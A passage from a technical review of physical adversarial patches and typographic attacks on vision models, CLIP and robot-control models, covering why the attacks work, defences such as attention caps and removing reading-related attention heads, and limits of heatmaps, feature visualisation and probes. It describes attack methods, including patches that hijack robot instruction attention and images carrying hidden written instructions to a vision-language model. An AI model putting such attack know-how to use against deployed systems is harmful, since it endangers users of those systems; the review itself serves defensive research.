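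To limit the damage, Yuan and colleagues cap the share of attention that any token can take. With $N$ tokens and a cap of $T$, they replace each matching score $A$ by

$$A'=\frac12\left(\frac{A}{1+|A|}+1\right)\log\left((N-1)\frac{T}{1-T}\right)$$

before applying the softmax. With a cap of 30%, the token that scored 8 in the earlier example would get about 3.5% of the attention, down from 94%.

In one model, the cap reduced the attack's score from 49.3 to 34.1, while accuracy on clean images barely changed (48.25 to 48.10 on the standard measure of overlap). Randomly deleting attention links as well lowered the attack's score only slightly more, to 33.7. The full defence cut the score of 79.2 to 51.7 and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.7 points. That loss is much smaller than the loss from shrinking receptive fields, but the defence offers no guarantee and leaves the attacker with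 considerable control. This may be partly because the cap applies to each token separately. The patches were 150 pixels wide and covered many tokens, and four tokens at the 30% limit could together take nearly two thirds of the attention in a 196-token model.

*PatchGuard* (2025), an anomaly detection paper unrelated to Xiang and colleagues' defence of the same name, argues that attention is harder to attack when each token draws on many others. This fits the benefit of a cap but seems to conflict with the finding that local attention is safer than global attention. The two results are compatible if how far attention reaches and how concentrated it is matter separately. Local windows stop a patch from directly affecting distant tokens, while evenly spread attention lets it affect every token, but only weakly.

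Some attention mechanisms prevent a single key from attracting every query. In deformable attention, for example, each query reads only a few sampled positions. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) describes an attack that gets around this restriction with two patches, one of which redirects the sampling towards the other.

### Patches that transfer between robots

In robot-control models, a patch can also interfere with the attention that links the words of an instruction to the image. *When Robots Obey the Patch* describes a patch designed to move the model's image features away from their clean values, draw the attention of the most influential words to itself, and make its own features resemble phrases such as "pick up" while differing from the current instruction.

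Lu, Yu and colleagues optimised patches on one family of models, OpenVLA-7B, and tested them on other families in a simulator. Each patch covered 5% of the image without hiding any objects. The table shows how often the robot completed its task.

| Model under attack | No patch | Patch made from simulated scenes | Patch made from real-robot recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft-w | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
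| OpenVLA-oft | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

The first two models are fine-tuned versions of OpenVLA, so they probably share many features with the model used to make the patch. The patches had little effect on π0, which has a different design and training history.

Optimizing the patch to capture attention contributed very little to these results. Without the attention term, a patch made from real recordings left OpenVLA-oft with a success rate of 62.5%, compared with 61.5% for the full method. With about 400 attempts per condition, that difference is well within chance. Without the terms that move the image features, the success rate was 85.75%, so those terms caused most of the drop. A patch that strongly changes the features might attract attention anyway, which would make a separate attention term redundant, but the comparison does not test this.

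The paper describes the attack as transferring across viewpoints, but its evidence is mostly about position. The optimisation included random positions, skews and rotations. In physical tests with patches in different places, a robot attempted three tasks three times each and failed every time. The paper reports no success rates for different camera angles. Defences for such models are at an early stage. In simulation, *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) raised task success from 26.0% to at most 32.4% by suppressing an internal feature that tracks the patch.

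### Position, contrast, distance and rotation

Averaging discards position, and global attention lets any token use information from any other. Both help explain why a patch can work beside an object without covering it. The transformer evidence applies less directly to physical patches, because Lovisotto and colleagues' patch exactly filled one of the squares into which ViT-B cuts its input, and a photographed patch will rarely align with those squares. A patch at least 31 pixels wide always fills at least one 16-pixel square, but its pattern may be shifted within that square. Chen and colleagues' digital tests showed that such shifts can greatly weaken an attack that was not optimised to withstand them.

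A dominant patch can also lose some contrast and still dominate. In the averaging example, where a sticker produces a toaster logit of 20 at 20 positions, the model still predicts toaster if printing and glare reduce that logit by 40%, to 12. In the attention example, a token with a score of 12 receives 99.9% of the attention. If its score falls by a third, to 8, it still receives 94%, but another loss of a third would leave it with about half.

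Distance uses up this margin faster because it reduces the patch's area as well as its detail. Doubling the distance cuts the area to a quarter. If the sticker then controls 5 positions instead of 20, the toaster logit needed at each one rises from 11.6 to about 70. In digital tests, smaller patches did much less damage. ViT-B's accuracy under attack was 0.1% with a patch 16 pixels wide and 50.1% with one 8 pixels wide. The robot model OpenVLA-oft completed 20.75% of its tasks when the patch covered 10% of the image, and 79.75% when it covered 3%. In both experiments, the attackers made a new patch for each size. A fixed patch seen from further away would probably do worse because it would also lose fine detail.

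Neither averaging nor attention explains why a patch would keep working when it rotates or the light changes colour. Both combine the activations that the patch produces, so they have little to combine if a rotation stops the relevant filters from responding. For example, Yuan and Zhang's printed patches almost never fooled a vision transformer in close, steep views, but often fooled it at similar angles from further away. They looked smaller from there, so the close-range failures were not caused by the patches taking up too little of the picture. The closer views probably weakened the features that the patches activated, or strengthened those of the real objects, before attention combined them.

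## Written words as physical attacks on CLIP

Most of the studies described so far either tested physical attacks or examined the model's internals, but research on misleading handwriting has done both. In a typographic attack, someone puts a written word into the scene, and CLIP assigns the picture to the class that the word suggests. Researchers found some of these attacks by examining CLIP's neurons, carried others out with pen and paper, and later located parts of the model that carry the effect.

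### Why CLIP learns to read

To match an image $I$ with a text $t$, CLIP compares a vector from its image network with one from its text network. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, write the match between the two as

$$\text{sim}(I,t)=\frac{M_{\text{image}}(I)\cdot M_{\text{text}}(t)}{\lVert M_{\text{image}}(I)\rVert\,\lVert M_{\text{text}}(t)\rVert}.$$

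Training raises CLIP's similarity score for images and captions that belong together. To classify an image, CLIP picks the class whose caption, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", has the highest score with that image.

This training does not distinguish a picture of a thing from a picture of its name. If the caption of a book cover photo repeats the title, the model can easily match the two by recognising the printed title. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) measured how common such pairs are in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images used to train many open versions of CLIP. Almost 55% of the images contained text, and in 61% of those the caption repeated at least one of the words exactly.

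LAION-2B probably overstates how often captions on the web repeat the text in their images. Its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard poorly matched image-caption pairs, and that model already gave higher scores to images whose text appeared in the caption. In CC12M, a collection built without CLIP, 37% of images contained text, and captions repeated it less often than in LAION-2B.

Lin and colleagues also trained their own models. Those trained only on images containing text were the best at recognising written words but much worse at recognising objects. A ResNet-50 version trained on 12 million such images reached 12.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 40.9% for one trained only on images without text. They then trained a larger model on 107 million image-caption pairs, excluding every image in which their software detected text. The average similarity between a picture of a word and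 the word itself was 0.163 for this model, 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for a version trained on LAION-2B. How well a CLIP model reads therefore depends heavily on its training images.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues were the first to describe the neurons involved. They worked mainly on the last convolutional layer of RN50-x4, an enlarged ResNet-50 version of CLIP. For each neuron, they generated an image that activates it strongly and collected the photographs that activated it most. They also rendered English words as images and recorded which ones the neuron responded to.

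One CLIP neuron responded to photographs of spiders, photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, and the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues call such neurons multimodal. For comparison, they show a person-detecting neuron from the older classifier InceptionV1 that did not respond significantly to drawings or text.

If a later layer relies on a multimodal neuron to recognise an object, attaching the object's written name to something else should cause the same error as attaching its picture. The team tested this by sticking wrong labels on everyday items. In the best-known example, they attached a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, the model was more confident in this answer than it had been in the right one.

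Goh and colleagues treat these photographs as a proof of concept, which gives little idea of how often the attack works. To measure that, they used software to write a text eight times across each of 1,000 ImageNet images, always in the same positions:

| Text written on the image | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
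| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

They found "shark" by trying out short class names and the other three by searching for neurons that respond to particular text. None of those three texts names its target. The neuron for piggy banks also responds to dollar signs and to the word "cheap". In this test, a simple classifier on top of CLIP's activations had learned from ImageNet photographs which neurons indicate a piggy bank, and the dollar signs then activated one of them. This is good evidence that the attack works through meaning, because a model that only compared spellings would have no basis for connecting "meow" with a cat.

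### The attention heads that carry the word

Studying neurons in the last layer can show where information about a word and an object combines, but not how the information about the word reached that layer. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced this process in five vision transformers from the OpenCLIP project, the largest with more than a billion parameters. They wrote a wrong class name at a random position on pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At each layer, they checked whether a simple classifier could recover the object and the word from the summary token. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network.

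To find the responsible attention heads, they placed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and scored each head by

$$T=\sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_t(x)}{\sum_{t}A_t(x)} .$$

Here $A_t(x)$ is the attention that the head gives to image token $t$ when it updates the summary token for image $x$. The fraction is the share of this attention on tokens containing text. In ViT-B, the smallest model, a few heads had unusually high scores, all in the second half of the network. The word became easy to recover from the summary token only after those heads.

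Hufe and colleagues then went down the ranking, setting each head's contribution to the summary token to zero and keeping the change if it improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images would have fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row brought no improvement. Each cell below gives accuracy before and after this procedure. RTA-100 is a set of 1,000 photographs with misleading words handwritten on sticky notes.

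| Model | Heads removed | RTA-100 photographs | Overlaid text | Ordinary ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 56.3 → 68.3% | 46.9 → 66.8% | 74.4 → 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 54.4 → 71.0% | 51.9 → 72.2% | 79.8 → 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 53.1 → 68.3% | 54.1 → 75.3% | 83.7 → 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 50.0 → 62.0% | 46.7 → 68.8% | 83.2 → 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.0 → 72.9% | 61.9 → 78.6% | 85.1 → 84.7% |

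The overlaid words had lowered these models' accuracy by between 23 and 37 percentage points, and removing the heads recovered 60% to 73% of that loss. The attack apparently also works partly through other components. A much simpler defence, which detects text in the image and blurs it, did better on overlaid text in all five models.

Removing these heads mostly damages reading, as expected if they mainly carry information about written words. Accuracy at recognising printed words fell by 8 to 30 points, while accuracy on two other ordinary image collections fell by at most 1.74 points.

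Hufe and colleagues also tested the heads without removing them, by shifting each head's attention between the image and the summary token. The more attention a head gave to the summary token, the less the written word affected the answer. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B seems to make a similar adjustment without intervention. It gives more attention to the image when text is present, including watermarks in ordinary photographs.

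The defence protects only the summary token. The image tokens still contain the word, and systems such as LLaVA, which connects CLIP to a language model, use those tokens too.

### Suppressing features and connections

Joseph and colleagues looked for features that respond to written text in a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features, applied to the last layer of one CLIP model, ViT-B/32. They selected the features that were clearly more active, on average, when ImageNet-100 pictures carried overlaid text, and added any others that pointed in a similar direction. Setting these 495 features, about 1% of the total, to zero lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

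Their tests all used real photographs, and Hufe and colleagues used the same three collections:

| Photographs with misleading notes | Joseph and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | Hufe and colleagues, ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 (1,000 photographs) | 66 → 72% | 56.3 → 68.3% |
| PAINT (110) | 63 → 67% | 58.2 → 72.7% |
| Materzyńska (180) | 54 → 79% | 53.9 → 85.0% |

Removing heads gave the larger improvement each time, but the two ViT-B models started with different accuracies, so this is not a controlled comparison of the methods. Hufe and colleagues' method gained 31 points on the Materzyńska photographs with ViT-B and 10 with ViT-L. The gains may vary so much because the photographs contain only eight different attack words.

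Żukowska and colleagues traced individual connections between components in CLIP ViT-B/32. They paired each image carrying overlaid text with the same image without it. Running the model on the image with text, they went through the connections one at a time and replaced each one's value with its value from the plain image. If this hardly changed the score for the class named by the text, they dropped the connection from the circuit.

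To turn a circuit into a defence, they averaged the difference that text makes to each component's output, which gives a direction $v$. During use, they subtract the part of the output $h$ that points along $v$:

$$h'=h-\alpha\,\max(0,c)\,v,\qquad c=\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. The results are averages over 13 attack words, all overlaid on ImageNet images by software:

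| Type of overlay | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8% | 57.0 → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6% | 57.1 → 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5 → 3.1% | 57.1 → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues report results at the suppression strength that cuts attack success by about 90%, which makes their reductions look larger than Hufe and colleagues' gains. The loss of ordinary accuracy is therefore more informative, and it was small except for words around the border. Suppressing the same number of connections outside the circuit did not have the same effect.

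Suppression also worked in early layers, which seems to conflict with Hufe and colleagues' finding that the word appears abruptly in the second half of their models. The two findings are compatible if tokens under the text begin to represent the word early and the heads copy it to the summary token later. Hufe and colleagues would have missed the earlier stage because they looked for the word only in the summary token.

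Even when the text is legible, an attack's success depends on the word used. Żukowska and colleagues tried 29 words before choosing their 13. Written once in large letters, "orange" succeeded on 56.5% of images, "wing" on 1.7% and "projectile" on none. The model can presumably read all three, but some words evidently shift the image summary towards the target caption much more than others.

### Why the attack survives a camera

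OpenAI attributed the success of attacks with photographed handwriting to CLIP's ability to "read text robustly". On this explanation, CLIP learned from photos of street signs, packaging and book covers, with text in many fonts, at many angles and in all kinds of light. A handwritten note activates features that this training made stable under those changes, so the attacker does not have to optimise anything.

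Some of the neurons fit this explanation. Goh and colleagues found one that detects words ending in "-ing" and reported that neurons of this type respond to rotated text and different font sizes. But they did not report how the neurons behind the piggy-bank or iPod errors respond as a note turns away from the camera.

The defences provide stronger evidence. Hufe and colleagues chose which heads to remove using words that software had added in Times New Roman, Georgia and Arial. Removing those heads raised accuracy on photographs of handwritten notes by 9 to 31 points across all five models and all three collections. Joseph and colleagues' features, also chosen on overlaid text, transferred to the same photographs. The same parts of the model therefore produce much of the effect whether software adds the word to an image or someone writes it on paper and photographs it.

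*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest collection of photographed attacks. Nine people used nine different phones to photograph 1,162 scenes, each with an object and an unrelated word handwritten on a sticky note. The handwriting, lighting and viewing angles varied naturally. For each photograph, the team made one copy with the writing covered and another with the same word added digitally in a standard font. They had 99 CLIP-type models label each image as either the object or the word. Accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points with handwriting and 36 with digital text.

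These matched copies give a rough destruction rate for handwriting, the measure Kurakin and colleagues used for printed perturbations. Among models that did well on the clean copies, the digital word fooled the average model in about 495 scenes, and the handwritten word fooled it in 341 of those. About 31% of the successful digital attacks therefore failed when handwritten. Kurakin and colleagues' rates ran from 12.5% to about 90%, so handwriting is not unusually durable by this measure. But the handwritten words also differed in shape from the digital ones, whereas Kurakin and colleagues printed the exact pattern that had worked digitally.

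Westerhoff and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the note covered more of the image, so the attack should weaken as the camera moves away. Models that divide the image into smaller squares were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they can detect smaller letters. Accuracy also depended heavily on training data, with versions of ViT-B/16 trained on different collections scoring between 68% and 92% on the photographs with handwriting.

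SCAM shows that the attack works in a natural mixture of conditions, but it provides little evidence about how any one note performs across them. Its 1,162 photographs contain 1,147 different pairings of object and word, so almost none of the pairings appears twice. To measure transfer across conditions, researchers would need to photograph one note from many positions, as Yuan and Zhang did with their printed patches, while recording the activity of the attention heads that Hufe and colleagues identified.

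Cisco researchers varied conditions more systematically, but they studied a different kind of attack, which hides written instructions to a vision-language model in an image. They changed the font size, applied visual transformations, and tested four models. The attack tended to succeed more often when a separate model matched the picture of the text more closely to the text itself. This fits the idea that the attack works as long as the text stays legible to a model, but a correlation across images does not identify the features responsible.

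### An apple with a label on it

Rohin Shah, who wrote about the neuron study in the Alignment Newsletter, objected to the claim that CLIP "thinks" it is looking at an iPod. The picture shows an apple with "iPod" written on a piece of paper, and CLIP may well represent both. But the test makes it complete a caption with a single class name, and no class is called "apple with a label". The writer Gwern Branwen replied with links to tests in which better-worded captions greatly reduced the error, and Shah took these as confirmation.

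Later results support Shah's point. Hufe and colleagues found that information about the object continued to build up in the summary token through the layers even when the image contained misleading text. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the CLIP model LLaVA uses to process images chose the object over the written word in only 33.9% of the SCAM photographs. LLaVA itself, which passes that model's output to a language model, chose the object 58.4% of the time in its 7-billion-parameter version and 84.9% in its 34-billion-parameter version. The object must therefore have been recoverable from CLIP's output in most of the photographs. However, LLaVA also draws on the image tokens, which may preserve more about the object than the summary token does.

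Asking a clearer question does not always remove the error. Westerhoff and colleagues asked LLaVA and similar systems which entity the image depicts, and one 8-billion-parameter version chose the object in only 39.5% of the photographs. GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, chose it in 96.8%.

Given this objection, an explanation of the attack only has to show how the word raises the score for "iPod" above the score for the apple. The attack can succeed even if CLIP detects the apple, so it again depends on the margin between two classes. It is still an adversarial example, because a person asked to name the object would say "apple" despite the label.

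### Patches that contain no words

CLIP is also vulnerable to changes unrelated to reading. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort wrote class names by hand, cropped them out and pasted them onto the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With the correct name added, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. An imperceptible change to the pixels could still make it give a wrong answer, even with the correct name visible. Adding a new sticker then restored the right answer, and the two steps could be repeated, with the latest change determining the answer each time. Fort also tried perturbing only the sticker and only the rest of the image, but found no simple pattern in the results. These tests were all digital, so they do not show whether the pixel changes would still work when photographed.

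This explanation applies only to models that have learned to recognise written words. Goh and colleagues say that typographic attacks work only on models with multimodal neurons, so they can't explain the toaster sticker on VGG16 or the turtle on Inception v3. A broader explanation might still apply if a perturbation keeps working across viewpoints and lighting when it activates something the model already recognises under many conditions. Copy/paste attacks with ordinary objects would also fit this explanation.

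This explanation fits optimised patches less well. CLIP's training images are full of writing, but hardly any would contain a pattern like the toaster sticker, and Azulay and Weiss found that networks are less stable on unfamiliar images. The handwritten notes are robust because of the model's training, but at least part of the sticker's robustness comes from optimisation over many conditions.

Hufe and colleagues' method for finding heads could be tried on such a patch, since computing the score only requires knowing which tokens the patch covers. The method might miss much of the effect, because Lovisotto and colleagues found that ordinary patches can do serious damage without capturing much attention. It would also give a low score to a head that always attends to the same place, even if the patch changed the content that the head passes on.

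## What heatmaps, feature visualisation and probes can show

Hufe and colleagues removed certain attention heads and measured the effect, which showed that those heads carry information about written words. Many papers on adversarial patches use simpler methods that read a model's activations without changing them. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) sorts interpretability methods into those that find associations, those that intervene inside the model, and those that explore "what if" alternatives. Heatmaps, feature visualisation and probes mostly find associations, so they can suggest which features a patch acts through but cannot prove that those features cause the error.

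### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), is one of the best-known heatmap methods. It uses the channels of a convolutional layer, usually the last. For a chosen class $c$, it averages the gradient of the logit over all $Z$ positions, which gives each channel $k$ a weight:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} .$$

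Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the channel's activation at position $(i,j)$. The heat at that position is the weighted sum of all the channels, with negative totals set to zero:

$$G^c_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

A position in the heatmap is hot if channels that raise the logit are active there. The map is coarse. In VGG-16 it has 14 by 14 positions, each corresponding to a 16-by-16-pixel square of the image.

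A ResNet's final steps are linear, so the heatmap values in its last convolutional layer are proportional to the local logit $z_c^{(i)}$ that Xiang and colleagues measured under patches, apart from a constant and except that the heatmap removes negative values. VGG-16 has more layers after the last convolution, so its heatmap is an approximation.

Selvaraju and colleagues checked their Grad-CAM maps against occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls. Across 2,510 ordinary photographs, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is weak, though the older methods they tested scored lower, between 0.168 and 0.220.

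Selvaraju and colleagues also digitally altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 assigned "airliner" a probability above 99.99%. The logit for "tiger cat" was then about 37 lower than that for "airliner", yet the "tiger cat" heatmap still covered the cat. They took this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise. It also shows that a class can have a clear heatmap even when the model is extremely unlikely to predict it.

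### Heat on the patch as an explanation

Papers often show a heatmap shifting onto a patch and offer this as the reason for the model's error. In *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch*, Wang and Wang (2023) added small pictures to photographs. An unaltered picture did not change ResNet-18's heatmap or its answer. After they slightly perturbed the picture, most of the heat moved onto it and the model misclassified the photograph. They conclude that the patch makes the model focus on the wrong area. But they note that the model's answer did not match what the picture showed, so the location of the heat does not explain why the model chose that class.

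*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that when a face has a patch on it, nearly all of the model's activation is at the patch. Its maps add up the squared activations of all channels, so they show where the network responds strongly, but not whether that response contributes to the wrong answer. Like Wang and colleagues' heatmaps of a swan, they also do not show which feature is involved.

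### Patches that the heatmap misses

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, tested whether a successful patch has to be hot. They pasted a patch covering 8.2% of the image into a corner, usually away from the main object. Since no other pixels changed, the patch had to be the cause of any new error. They chose the patch $z$ to minimise

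$$\ell(\tilde x;t)+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)\in\text{patch}}\hat G^t_{ij}(\tilde x),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the image with the patch and $t$ is a randomly chosen target class. The first term is small when the network outputs the target. The second is the share of the target's heat that falls inside the patch.

| Network | Patch | Images classified as the target | Heat inside the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
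| VGG-19 | Ordinary | 99.98% | 76.3% |
| VGG-19 | Optimised to avoid heat | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | Ordinary | 100% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-34 | Optimised to avoid heat | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 71.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | Optimised to avoid heat | 93.6% | 5.3% |

The VGG-19 figures come from 50,000 ImageNet images and the others from 5,000. A uniform heatmap would put 8.2% of the heat inside the patch, so the new patches were no hotter than the rest of the picture.

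Heatmaps put little or no heat on some patches that hadn't been trained to evade them. Subramanya and colleagues made one patch for each of 20 classes, each meant to work on many images, and tested them on a network trained to produce better heatmaps. The "bus" patch succeeded on 92.6% of images with 0.0% of the heat inside it, and the "plant" patch succeeded on 98.7% with 1.1%.

Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does not reliably highlight the true cause of a prediction. This is right if "cause" means the pixels that changed. But in ResNet-34, a last-layer heatmap correctly shows where that layer holds positive evidence for the target, and most of that evidence was outside the patch. The patch presumably put it there, since receptive fields in the last layer span the whole picture. It is therefore a mistake to assume that evidence at one position in the last layer came from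 the pixels directly beneath it.

Occlusion was harder to fool, probably because it changes pixels and measures how the network's output changes. On the network trained for better heatmaps, patches optimised against Grad-CAM contained 31.6% of the heat in the occlusion maps, compared with 3.2% in the Grad-CAM maps. Ordinary patches contained 80.4% of the heat in the occlusion maps.

*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) describes patches that are hard for people to see and were not designed to influence heatmaps. Grad-CAM's hottest point was still outside the patch in 53.7% of attacked images for ResNet-50 and 81.3% for a Swin Transformer. These measurements, like those of Subramanya and colleagues, come from digital images. Printed stickers made with a version of the method fooled a classifier in 70% of photographs, but the test covered only five objects, with five photographs of each.

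### Pictures of what excites a unit

Feature visualisation looks for the input that excites a particular unit most:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\, a_{l,j}(x),$$

where $a_{l,j}$ is the activation of unit $j$ in layer $l$. Software usually starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation. Alternatively, it can search the training set for the photographs that excite the unit most. To study a patch, a researcher could find the units that respond most when the patch enters the frame, then visualise them to see whether they seem to detect shiny metal, round shapes or something less recognisable.

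Brown and colleagues made their toaster sticker with a search similar to feature visualisation, restricted to a small region and averaged over many scenes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses the same kind of optimisation both to visualise units in convolutional networks and vision transformers and to generate adversarial examples.

It is unclear whether feature visualisations explain how a network processes photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) generated a picture for each class in InceptionV1 and compared its activations with those from photographs of the same class. Through the first two thirds of the network, a generated "cat" was about as similar to real cats as a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane was. The similarity increased only in the last third.

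Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network, but not to confirm a hypothesis about it. The mismatch might be less serious for optimised patches because they are also unnatural patterns, which the network may process more like generated pictures than like photographs of objects. Running the same comparison on photographs of a printed patch would test this.

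Knowing where a function reaches its maximum also reveals little about its values elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, without strong assumptions about a unit, the images that excite it most and least can't guarantee a correct prediction of its response to a new image, or even of whether that response will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. A picture that strongly excites a unit is therefore a poor guide to how the unit will respond when the same pattern is tilted or dimly lit.

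### Changing the pictures by changing the model

Someone with access to a model's weights can make its visualisations misleading. Geirhos and colleagues added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from generated pictures. The altered units responded normally to photographs, but visualising them could produce any image the researchers chose, such as the *Mona Lisa*. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They used another method to make the visualisations of all 512 units in a ResNet-50 layer nearly identical without changing the model's accuracy.

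Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, changed both the pictures that feature visualisation generates for a unit and the training photographs that activate the unit most. They fine-tuned AlexNet, an older classifier, so that every unit in a layer responded strongly to images close to two chosen ones. The network's outputs stayed nearly the same, and its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

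In one of the two AlexNet layers tested, the units still ranked images by activation in roughly the same order as before (rank correlation 0.75). In the other, the correlation was −0.28, so the units themselves had probably changed. The new pictures for that layer may partly reflect what its units now do.

Nanfack and colleagues also studied visual circuits, which they build by keeping the connections that most affect a chosen unit. In the example they illustrate, the first manipulation left at least half of the main channels in each earlier layer in place. They then designed a second manipulation that lowers the ranking of the most important connections. It changed the circuits substantially while largely preserving the chosen unit's responses and the network's accuracy, but it worked less well on several circuits at once. The same method can therefore find different circuits in two networks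 that give nearly the same answers.

These manipulations require changing a model's weights, which a person with a sticker cannot do, so they are mainly a problem for anyone auditing a model that somebody else trained. The comparison in the unaltered InceptionV1 is more relevant to a physical attack on an ordinary model.

### Linear probes on attacked images

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the image from a layer's activations $h$:

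$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}} .$$

Researchers train the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$ on labelled examples, such as pictures with and without round objects. If the probe works on new images, the layer contains information about the labelled property, or about something that usually accompanies it. That information does not necessarily affect the model's output.

Preliminary experiments applied probes to CLIP under digital attack. The researchers used about 2,600 training images of fruit and vegetables, and trained a separate probe for each property in each layer. They then perturbed a picture of a lemon until a classifier built on CLIP labelled it a tomato. In the last layer, the probe for an oval shape gradually stopped responding, and the probe for a sphere began to respond. The outputs of the sphere probes in the first layer and a middle layer hardly changed. When the target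 was a banana, the outputs of the probes for yellow stayed the same throughout, as expected for a colour that both fruits share.

This fits the idea that some attacks change meaningful features in later layers, but the evidence is a handful of examples. The researchers had not finished labelling the images and were not confident that the probes measured the intended properties. If most of the round objects in the training images were tomatoes and similar foods, the "sphere" probe may have learned to recognise those classes instead of their shape, in which case its output would rise simply because the attack had succeeded.

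The researchers also suggested detecting attacks by checking whether probes in early and late layers disagree, but they had not tested this properly. Probes can also be used to look for the patch itself, as Horiba and colleagues do in robot-control models.

### Comparing photographs of the same object

All these methods work on photographs as well as on digital images. With paired photographs like those suggested earlier for the stop sign, a researcher could calculate the patch's effect on each feature $k$ under conditions $c$:

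$$\Delta_k(c)=h_k(\text{with patch},c)-h_k(\text{without patch},c).$$

A feature persists if this difference stays large as the angle and light change. Some recent studies have made parts of this comparison. *AdvSerial* (2026) compared a pedestrian detector's features in 525 real-world images with an adversarial texture and 525 without it. On a two-dimensional map of the features, the two sets overlapped but were shifted relative to each other. The detector's confidence was mostly above 0.8 without the texture and between 0 and 0.6 with it.

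*AdvSerial* interprets the displacement as a consistent shift in one direction and as confirmation that the texture suppresses features specific to people. This overstates the evidence, because the map comes from t-SNE, which keeps similar images close together but does not preserve directions. In some regions the clean and adversarial images nearly overlapped, so the size of the shift seems to depend on the scene.

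*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows a detector's feature maps for ordinary and camouflaged vehicles. Camouflage weakened the responses and spread out their peaks. The comparison does not follow individual features as the camera moves.

Other studies vary the conditions carefully but analyse the detector's output. In *AngleRoCL*, Ji, Fu and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make fake stop signs and trained a new prompt word that made the signs work from more angles. They photographed printed signs from 15 angles, up to 70 degrees to either side. Adding the word raised the average success rate from 28.4% to 51.8% with one generation method and from 22.7% to 65.9% with another.

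They also tested which visible properties of the signs mattered. Without the new word, asking the generator for signs in unusual colours cut the success rate across angles from 56.6% to 21.2% on the detector YOLOv5, but only from 75.0% to 71.8% on RT-DETR. YOLOv5 evidently depends more on colour than RT-DETR does, but the test does not show which internal features are responsible.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) measures how well detectors and defences perform on 540 frames of 30 printed patches, photographed at five light levels, three distances and angles of up to 90 degrees to either side. Recording a detector's activations on similar photographs, and on photographs of the same scenes without patches, would provide most of the data needed to calculate $\Delta_k(c)$. The reconstructed scenes that Yuan and Zhang use to test one fixed patch could supply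 many more viewpoints, but they would miss some effects of a real camera.

Suppose such a study found an attack that works at up to 40 degrees and fails at 60, and measured these changes in three features:

| Feature | 0° | 20° | 40° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Feature A persists at 60 degrees, so it cannot be sufficient for the attack. Features B and C both vary in strength with the attack's success. Either could be responsible, or both could weaken because the patch looks narrower from the side. Photographing a harmless sticker of the same size and colours would help rule out features that respond to any sticker.

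A probe trained on frontal photographs could miss a feature that the network still represents in a different form at other angles. Ding found that differences between activations can turn through a circle as the camera moves, so the probe's fixed direction $w$ may stop matching the feature. Training on several angles would reduce this problem. But if B and C rise and fall together in every photograph, the researcher cannot separate their effects by observation and has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

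## Changing internal activations to test a cause

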